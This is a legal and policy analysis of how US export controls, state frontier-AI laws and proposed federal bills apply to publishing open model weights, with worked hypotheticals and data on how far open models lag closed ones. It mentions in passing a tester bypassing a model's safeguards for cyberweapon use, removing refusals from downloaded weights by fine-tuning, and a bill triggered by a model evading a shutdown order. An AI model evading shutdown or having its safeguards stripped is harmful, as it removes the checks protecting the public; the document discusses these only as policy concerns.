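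On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Many lawyers wrote about 4E091 as if it no longer existed. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because Commerce had announced a rescission without completing one. Commerce had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and had withdrawn it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

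The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that limited Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that rule removed. BIS wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. The weights of an ordinary language model now most likely fall into EAR99. They remain subject to the regulations, so Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on them by other means.

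### Whether an upload is an export

Under the first definition in section 734.13 of the regulations, an export is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" by any means. Emailing weights to a colleague in Toronto is an export, and so is carrying them there on a laptop.

The second kind, a deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Section 734.15 defines release as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or exchanging either with them in speech or writing. If a laboratory in Boston gives a copy of its weights to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, it has probably made a deemed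 export to Canada.

Deemed exports probably include weights, but there is some doubt because they do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Weights resemble object code in that people can't read them. However, BIS treated weights as technology when it created 4E091, and the government would presumably do so again. The distinction matters mainly for foreign employees, since sending object code abroad is still an export.

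Uploading weights publicly effectively sends them abroad, because anyone in Berlin or Beijing can download them even if the developer sends the files only to a server in Virginia. BIS has long counted making software available for download outside the United States as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In several advisory opinions, BIS took the view that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, so long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

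### The order to Anthropic

Commerce departed from that position on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an "is informed" letter in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's name about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An "is informed" letter is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce can send such letters without publishing a rule or inviting comment, and had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

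The licence requirement covered any export of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the reason for the control. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had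 no plans to impose the same control on comparable models from other companies, which makes it harder to accept that the reason was purely technical.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither fits well. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce restricted all foreign nationals and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The other provision, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It is broader, but it leaves open whether giving someone access to a model is an export.

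Commerce first authorised release to specific trusted partners, then lifted the controls altogether after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the models had been down for 18 days, and argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models and showed customers that Washington had a "kill switch" for American ones. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) attributes the reversal to the difficulty of sustaining a restriction while rivals offered similar capabilities. That may be right, though the government could equally say that it had got the safeguards it wanted.

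In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, filed in Washington on 23 June, the plaintiff argued that Commerce had no authority to treat use of a hosted model as a release of technology. The controls ended about a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule on this.

### Why weights are an easier case than access

The argument against the order starts from the fact that Fable's users get answers but never see its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the law too, and in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

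One government reply is that a foreign company could distill the model, so giving it access amounts to handing over the model. According to Harvard Law Review, the possibility of distillation should not make access a release, because the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though people can, with effort, reverse-engineer source code from it.

The other reply is that the answers themselves can count as technology. An essay in Just Security argues that the regulations cover information needed to make or use a controlled item, whether a person or an AI produced it. This is persuasive for answers that explain how to build a controlled missile part, but it doesn't obviously justify an order covering every answer to every foreigner, most of whom want help with ordinary tasks such as editing spreadsheets. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would also require showing that Anthropic's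 filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

A developer that hands over its weights gives the recipient the technology itself, so the case for calling it an export doesn't depend on a theory about distillation or outputs. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, and Harvard Law Review accepts that access to them is probably a release. An open-weight developer therefore has a weaker argument than Anthropic had that it isn't exporting anything. Its better argument is that the exclusion for published material protects it.

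### The published exclusion

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and therefore outside the regulations, when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by being posted on a website open to the public. Commerce cannot use these regulations to require a licence for sending weights that meet this test anywhere, however capable the model is.

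The Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might have helped Anthropic because its software had been widely disseminated. That seems doubtful, since the public could use Fable but could not obtain its weights, and having many customers is not the same as publishing the software.

The terms of release can also stop a model from qualifying for the exclusion. WilmerHale warned in 2025 that whether an open-weight model counted as published would depend on its licence. Apache 2.0 should qualify, since anyone may copy the files and pass them on. A licence that bars commercial use but allows free copying probably qualifies too, because the test concerns restrictions on dissemination, not use. A laboratory has not published its model in this sense if it makes each applicant fill in a form, approves only some applicants and forbids those it approves to share the files, even if it calls the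 model open.

Commerce can also narrow the exclusion. It has already done so for some encryption software and for certain files that machines can use to make guns. Both remain subject to the regulations even if they are posted online. A similar exception for powerful models would not require a new Act of Congress. The 2018 Act also exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so Commerce could make the change quickly.

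### Whether Commerce can demand a licence before the upload

The exclusion clearly protects weights that are already public. It is much less clear whether Commerce can require a licence to upload weights that are still private on the laboratory's servers. Export controls can stop an open release only if Commerce has this power, and lawyers can read the regulations either way.

On one reading, which favours the government, the exclusion applies only to technology that "has been" made available. Weights are therefore unpublished technology until they are released, and uploading them for foreigners to download is an export. Commerce could send an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for that export, and a laboratory that uploaded the weights without one could not use their publication as a defence, because publishing them was the violation. The section also covers manuscripts and similar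 works that an author submits to a journal or conference before publication, which would hardly be necessary if the exclusion already covered every step towards publication.

The other reading is that the exclusion covers the act of publishing as well as its result. Official questions and answers once printed with the regulations support this reading. In one example, a scientist who planned to publish controlled research in a foreign journal needed no licence to send the paper abroad, because the rules did not cover technology made public by the transaction in question. Section 734.7 also does not refer to release after government approval, unlike the definition of public information in the separate regulations on military weapons.

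The history of 4E091 supports the same conclusion. BIS wrote in 2025 that it would not require a licence to export the weights of open-weight models. It is very unlikely to have meant that the first upload needed a licence, because every open-weight model starts out as a private file, and developers would then have needed permission before they could use the exemption.

The second reading is stronger when Commerce has sent no letter. It fits the official guidance, and American companies have released weights for years without asking Commerce. A letter naming the model would make the case closer, since Commerce would be imposing a specific requirement while the weights were still private, and judges often defer to the executive on national security. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a laboratory would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers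 or violated the Constitution.

Even a legally weak letter from Commerce might delay a release for a while. Anthropic had good arguments against the June order and still obeyed it within hours. Most laboratories planning an open release would likewise accept a delay rather than risk criminal penalties. But Commerce would have to send the letter before the weights were published. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, which would be long enough to send a letter, but a laboratory that announced and uploaded a model on the same morning would give no warning.

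A licence requirement is also poorly suited to open publication. A Just Security essay on software export bans argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, "destroying the core of open access". A developer can run such checks on a few business customers but not on everyone who might later copy the weights. The Commerce Department would have to either license publication to the whole world or refuse a licence, which would amount to a ban.

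### The encryption cases

The government has tried to license the publication of computer code before. In the 1990s it required licences to put strong encryption programs on the internet, and two academics sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, designed an encryption method as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him 2–1. It held that source code could express ideas, and that the export licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not effectively review their decisions.

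Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas.

Neither case gives a laboratory a secure right to publish weights. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, but the government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing. The panel had also limited its decision to source code and declined to say that all software is expressive. In *Junger*, the court accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and does not restrict more speech than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard. A year later, in *Universal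 City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

The First Amendment claim is harder to make for weights than for source code. People write source code, and others can read it to learn how a program works, whereas a training process produces weights, and nobody can read a file of 400 billion numbers as an explanation. A laboratory could reply that researchers learn much from studying weights, and that publishing them is how it shares its results. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

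The procedural part of *Bernstein* may therefore be the most useful to a laboratory. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless", and a similar letter blocking publication would have much the same faults the panel found in the encryption rules. A system with published criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would be easier to defend, even if a court decided weights were speech.

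### Where the controls can work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". Downloading is not one of them, because the regulations exclude published weights.

The government has better opportunities to apply export controls before weights are published. While weights are private, the exclusion for published material doesn't apply, so Commerce can control their transfer to a foreign company or employee. The same power could apply to a distributed training run whose participants send one another unpublished weights. The government can intervene even earlier by controlling chips, which are easier to control because they are physical goods that few companies can make. The November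 2026 rule fits this approach because it tightened controls on computing power while abolishing the category for weights.

The June episode suggests another reason to act before publication. Commerce lifted its order in exchange for better safeguards, which Anthropic could add because it ran the models on its own servers. A developer that has already published its weights could not make the same offer.

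### An American laboratory about to upload a model

Suppose a fictional Oregon company, Larch, has trained a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula. Larch plans to put the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Two weeks before publishing the weights, the developer sends a copy to a testing firm in London and gives another to a Canadian engineer in its Portland office. The first transfer is an export and the second is probably a deemed export, because the weights are still private. With 4E091 gone, the weights are most likely EAR99, so neither transfer needs a licence. The first would need one if the testing firm were on the Entity List.

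If Commerce does nothing, Larch can upload on Thursday with little legal risk. The regulations have had no entry for weights since November, and even when there was one, BIS didn't require licences for open releases. Once the files are public, the exclusion for published material applies to Larch and to everyone who copies the files.

Suppose an "is informed" letter arrives on Wednesday, requiring a licence for any export of the model or release to a foreign person. The Canadian engineer would have to stop working with the weights. Larch could not limit the download to Americans, because Hugging Face cannot reliably check nationality. Its lawyers would probably tell it to postpone the upload, apply for a licence and prepare a lawsuit based on the exclusion and the First Amendment. They might well expect to win, but Larch would still lose weeks or months. If it uploaded on Thursday anyway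 and a court later accepted the government's reading, the company and its managers could face prosecution.

A letter that arrives on Friday is too late to stop this model's release, because the weights are already outside the regulations and other people have copied them. Commerce could still require a licence for anything Larch has not published, such as its training code or the next version of the model.

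If Larch had instead put the files behind an approval form and forbidden users to share them, the weights would not count as published, and Friday's letter would apply to every later download by a foreigner. A laboratory that restricts access out of caution is therefore more exposed to export controls than one that gives its model to everybody.

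## Judging what state frontier-model laws and rival federal bills require of an open release

Frontier-model laws regulate an American laboratory directly, wherever its users live, whereas export controls affect its releases only because an upload sends weights abroad. These laws cover developers of the largest models, defined by training compute and usually also by a financial threshold, and aim to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, but none of the three prohibits a company from publishing weights on the ground that the model is dangerous. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have prohibited such releases in some cases, and a Senate draft reported in September 2026 would give the federal government the power to do so.

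### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". It also had to write a safety protocol, test the model before release and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

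Critics said that no open release could comply with the shutdown duty, because a developer can shut down its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

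Defenders, including the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. The final text supports them. It defines a full shutdown as halting the training of a covered model, along with the operation of any covered model "controlled by a developer" and any derivatives the developer controls. A company that had published its weights would have needed a way to stop its own training runs and servers, but not other people's copies.

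The bill's treatment of modified copies was a more serious obstacle. A "covered model derivative" could be an exact copy, a copy combined with other software, or a fine-tuned copy. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The ban on risky releases also covered harm from derivatives, and it lacked the limit "controlled by a developer" that the bill used elsewhere.

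Under the definition, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes a copy whose safeguards were removed by a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning. The drafters probably did not intend this exclusion, and it would not have helped developers much, because the safety protocol had to explain how testing dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. A company about to publish weights would therefore have had to consider what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

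Defenders could answer that the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and that it did not count harm from information the public could easily find elsewhere. An earlier, stricter version, which LegiPlex reproduces, required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. The legislature dropped this requirement from the final bill.

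Some open releases could have complied with SB 1047, so the claim that none could was too strong. A company could have published a model that had no dangerous abilities to begin with. It probably could not have published one that would help build a weapon once someone fine-tuned away its refusals, though it might have been allowed to offer the same model through an API with filters. For the most capable open models, SB 1047 could have worked as a ban because of its release clause rather than its shutdown duty.

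Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he objected to choosing which models to cover by size and cost, because this would miss smaller models used in risky settings.

### California's SB 53

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, which has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

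Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the act defines as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". By the time of release, any frontier developer must post a transparency report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

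Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In it, the company explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it weighs the results when deciding whether to deploy. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

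The act does not require the state's permission for a release. The framework must describe how the company secures its "unreleased" weights, which implies that the drafters expected developers to release other weights. The act mentions open source only in a list of groups whose views the Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the definitions each year.

However, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises that the developer will never publish a model that passes a certain bioweapons test, the act bars it from publishing one. The developer may change its framework, but it must post the new version and a justification within 30 days.

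SB 53 also drops SB 1047's approach to modified copies. A startup might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tune it with another 10^22. On the most natural reading, the startup would not be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used". The original developer would not have to write a transparency report for the startup's version either, because it isn't deploying that version.

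### New York's deleted prohibition

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 came closer to SB 1047. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law removed both this prohibition and a yearly audit requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and replaces it with rules close to California's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, treat this version as final. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

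The thresholds, transparency reports and frameworks match California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A large developer can be fined as much as $1 million the first time it breaks the law and as much as $3 million each time after that.

New York also added a condition on release that resembles a licence but is easy to meet. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The act does not empower the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of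 any other penalty.

A developer would struggle to avoid the act by staying out of New York, because it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" there even in part, and any popular open model will have users in the state. The act could also cover a large Chinese developer, although collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult. New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

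Incident reporting is difficult for developers of open models. If a criminal removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy and uses it to help kill someone, the developer may learn of it only from the news, or never. Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), covered reports on models that an unaffiliated party had modified, and allowed the developer to describe the limits of its knowledge. The amended act's reporting section omits this language, but its 72-hour deadline starts running only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred or learned enough to reasonably believe that one did. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

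### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor. Developers must file a disclosure statement like New York's from 1 January 2027 and renew it annually, while the framework and yearly audit requirements start on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the fines match New York's.

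The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has substantially complied, and lists any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

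The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. It doesn't approve models, and the company can publish weights without waiting for an audit. An auditor might later find that a release broke the framework, which could lead to a fine, but the weights would already be public.

Two details of the text fit open models poorly. The company must keep the full audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but it is hard to say when a downloadable model stops being deployed. The Illinois definition of deployment excludes giving others a model mainly for "researching" it. A laboratory that shares weights with approved researchers could probably rely on this exclusion, but one that posts them under Apache 2.0 could not, because that license lets anyone use them for any purpose.

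### Other state bills

State legislatures have mostly copied the disclosure approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 with the three enacted laws, and describes a growing consensus around publishing and following safety frameworks. That consensus does not include a ban on release. Connecticut's SB 5, adopted in 2026, also regulates frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. An alternative Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have let developers satisfy its safety rules by accepting the European Union's requirements or entering an agreement with a federal agency.

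Michigan's 2025 bill may go furthest. It could make Michigan the first state to hold companies liable for preventing cyberattacks and other threats that AI enables, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). Such liability would worry open-weight developers more than a reporting duty, because they cannot cut off a customer who turns out to be a hacker. The New York AI Act, which the state Senate passed in 2026, would require audits of high-risk systems, but it addresses discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

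### Federal proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that could stop an open release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

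Much of this was unsettled in September 2026, and the negotiators had not published any text. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the bill as the most likely route to action that year but reported disagreement over how far it should go.

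Officials would have reason to use this power more strictly on an open release than on an API to the same model, because they could not recall the weights later. A company could respond with the prior-restraint argument from the encryption cases. That argument would be weaker here because the company would have a right to go to court, and the *Bernstein* panel faulted the encryption rules partly for lacking adequate judicial review.

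Safety groups want the bill to go further. In a joint letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules. The dispute over state law matters less to open releases than the blocking power does, because none of the three state laws would have stopped a company from publishing a model it considered safe. Overriding them would spare the company some reports and audits.

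The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has no reported power of this kind. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

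President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, and the testing framework that followed in August excludes open models. This spares open developers a delay, but open models need testing more than closed ones, because only a closed model's developer can fix every copy after launch.

### Shutting down a model that anyone can download

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, as described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow down a dangerous model. Possible triggers include a model evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million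 of economic damage. The bill would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI and, generally, models developed with at least $100 million of computing power. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

A company with a closed model can obey such an order by switching off its servers, or throttle the model by assigning it fewer chips or limiting each customer's requests. If the model is open, the company can still shut down or throttle its own service, delete the files from its Hugging Face page and ask other hosts to follow. But copies on private machines would keep running at whatever speed their owners' hardware allows.

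An off switch built into the release would not work, because any check for permission to run would sit in the software around the weights, which a user can edit or replace. An order to hosting platforms and cloud companies would be more effective. SB 1047 included a similar provision, which would have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. It applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so it would not have covered many smaller hosts.

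The Lieu–Moran bill would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. Its effect on open releases depends on whether this requirement covers only the systems a company controls or every copy. SB 1047's drafters settled that question for their bill, but the answer for Lieu–Moran is unclear from Politico's account. If the requirement covers only systems the company controls, an open release could comply, and an order would do little about downloaded copies. If it covers every copy, no company could publish weights and still comply, so the bill would ban open releases by covered companies without mentioning them.

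### A reward for releasing weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, starts from the opposite concern, that American companies release too little. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation. The institute proposes requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

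The proposal responds to the problem that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a business that builds on one does not know whether a successor will come. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to serve the same model, which would push its price towards the cost of computing.

The deal's weakness is that a laboratory can decline it. The antitrust protection may be worth less to a laboratory than keeping its models closed, especially since the institute notes that companies hold back even old models partly for fear of distillation. Unless Congress defined "capable", a laboratory could also comply by publishing a model far behind its best. The evaluation would also restrict releases, but less strictly than the Senate's. Failing it would excuse the company from releasing that model but would not by itself make publication illegal.

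### One release under each law

Suppose an American company, Tamarack, earned $600 million in 2026, all of it from AI. In March 2027, it plans to publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Tamarack exceeds both thresholds in all three states, so it is a large frontier developer. Before publishing the weights, it can send them to outside testers without triggering a transparency report, because none of the three laws counts sharing a model for evaluation as deployment.

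Coverage under the federal bills would also depend on the cost of training. On H100s running at 40% of their peak, the run would take about 139 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $280 million, well over the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. The table treats the three federal bills as if Congress had passed them in their reported form.

| Measure | Before release | At release | After release | Could it stop the release? |
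|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow a framework; assess catastrophic risks | Transparency report with risk summaries | Report incidents within 15 days | Only if Tamarack's own framework rules it out |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and fee | As in California | Report incidents within 72 hours | Until Tamarack files and pays; then as in California |
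| Illinois SB 315 (in stages) | Disclosure statement and fee | Transparency report | Report incidents within 72 hours; framework and yearly audits from 2028 | Until Tamarack files and pays; from 2028, also if its framework rules it out |
| August 2026 testing framework (voluntary) | Nothing, since it leaves out open models | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Senate draft | Design the model to prevent catastrophes; perhaps prove it to the commerce secretary | Wait if the government blocks the model | Possibly answer for failures of care | Yes |
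| AI Kill Switch Act | Build the capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend | Nothing reported | Report incidents; obey orders | Yes, if the capacity must cover downloaded copies |
| Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year | Nothing reported | Audits continue | No such power reported |

If Tamarack had earned $400 million instead, the states would still require a transparency report and incident reports from it, but it would not face the fines described above for missing them, which apply only to large frontier developers. If it had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, none of the three state laws would apply to the release, whatever it earned.

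### Bans and liability

A ban and a liability rule can both keep weights private. A ban makes the release itself illegal, and a court can usually stop it before anyone is hurt. A liability rule lets the company publish but makes it pay damages if harm follows and a court holds it responsible. The Senate's blocking power would create bans on particular models. SB 1047 combined the two approaches, since the attorney general could have asked a court to forbid a release and could also have sought damages.

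The fines in the current state laws are too small to deter much. California's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.4% of what Tamarack spent on training. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of 10% of the training cost, about $28 million for Tamarack, for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and 30% for later ones. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, 30 days of fines at the top rate would equal Tamarack's revenue for the year.

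Ordinary lawsuits are a larger risk than the state fines. The New York and Illinois acts give private people no right to sue over a violation, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. But all three leave other law in place, so the victims of an attack could sue Tamarack for negligence. They would have to prove that publishing the weights was careless and that the company shared fault with the attacker. Tamarack's framework and risk assessments might become evidence of what it knew.

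Open release makes this liability harder to manage, because Tamarack could still be sued over copies it could neither monitor nor fix. A single catastrophe of the size the state laws describe could cost more than the company earns in a year. A cautious board might therefore keep the weights private even though every law in force allowed their release. A small developer with few assets has less to lose, so the same liability would deter it less.

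## Listing the open models that would remain without distributed training

If a law or lawsuit forces one American company to keep its weights private, other publishers can still release theirs. Distributed training is necessary only if every other source of open models fails. The four other sources are copies people have already downloaded, companies in other countries, American companies that still publish, and laboratories that train on donated or public computers.

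### Weights already downloaded

A downloaded model keeps working as well as it did at first, as long as its owner has machines that can run it. None of the measures described so far would delete it from a private disk. But it falls behind newer closed models in capability, and its training data becomes outdated.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this ageing in days. For each major open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models over time on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in December 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the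 best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Without a better open model, the lag grows by one day every day. If releases had stopped on 3 December 2026, it would develop like this:

| Date | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 177 days |
| 3 June 2027 | 275 days | 359 days |
| 3 December 2027 | 458 days (15 months) | 542 days (18 months) |

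The lag in days would grow even if closed models stopped improving, so the gap in scores is a better measure of how much worse the old model is. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which is 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The top closed score had risen by at most 45 points in the previous 177 days. At that pace, the gap would reach roughly 120 points after a year without new open models, about four times its present size.

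Epoch AI found a somewhat longer lag, averaging four months between January and May 2026, and compared the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open models four to seven months behind, depending on the skill tested. Adding a year to these estimates gives a lag of 16 to 19 months. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case all these figures are too low.

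Whether a lag of that size matters depends on the task. Many companies still run workflows built on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, according to Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. A model that sorts invoices correctly today will still do so next year. Users can also fine-tune an old model for a particular task, though the result is unlikely to match a new base model across all tasks.

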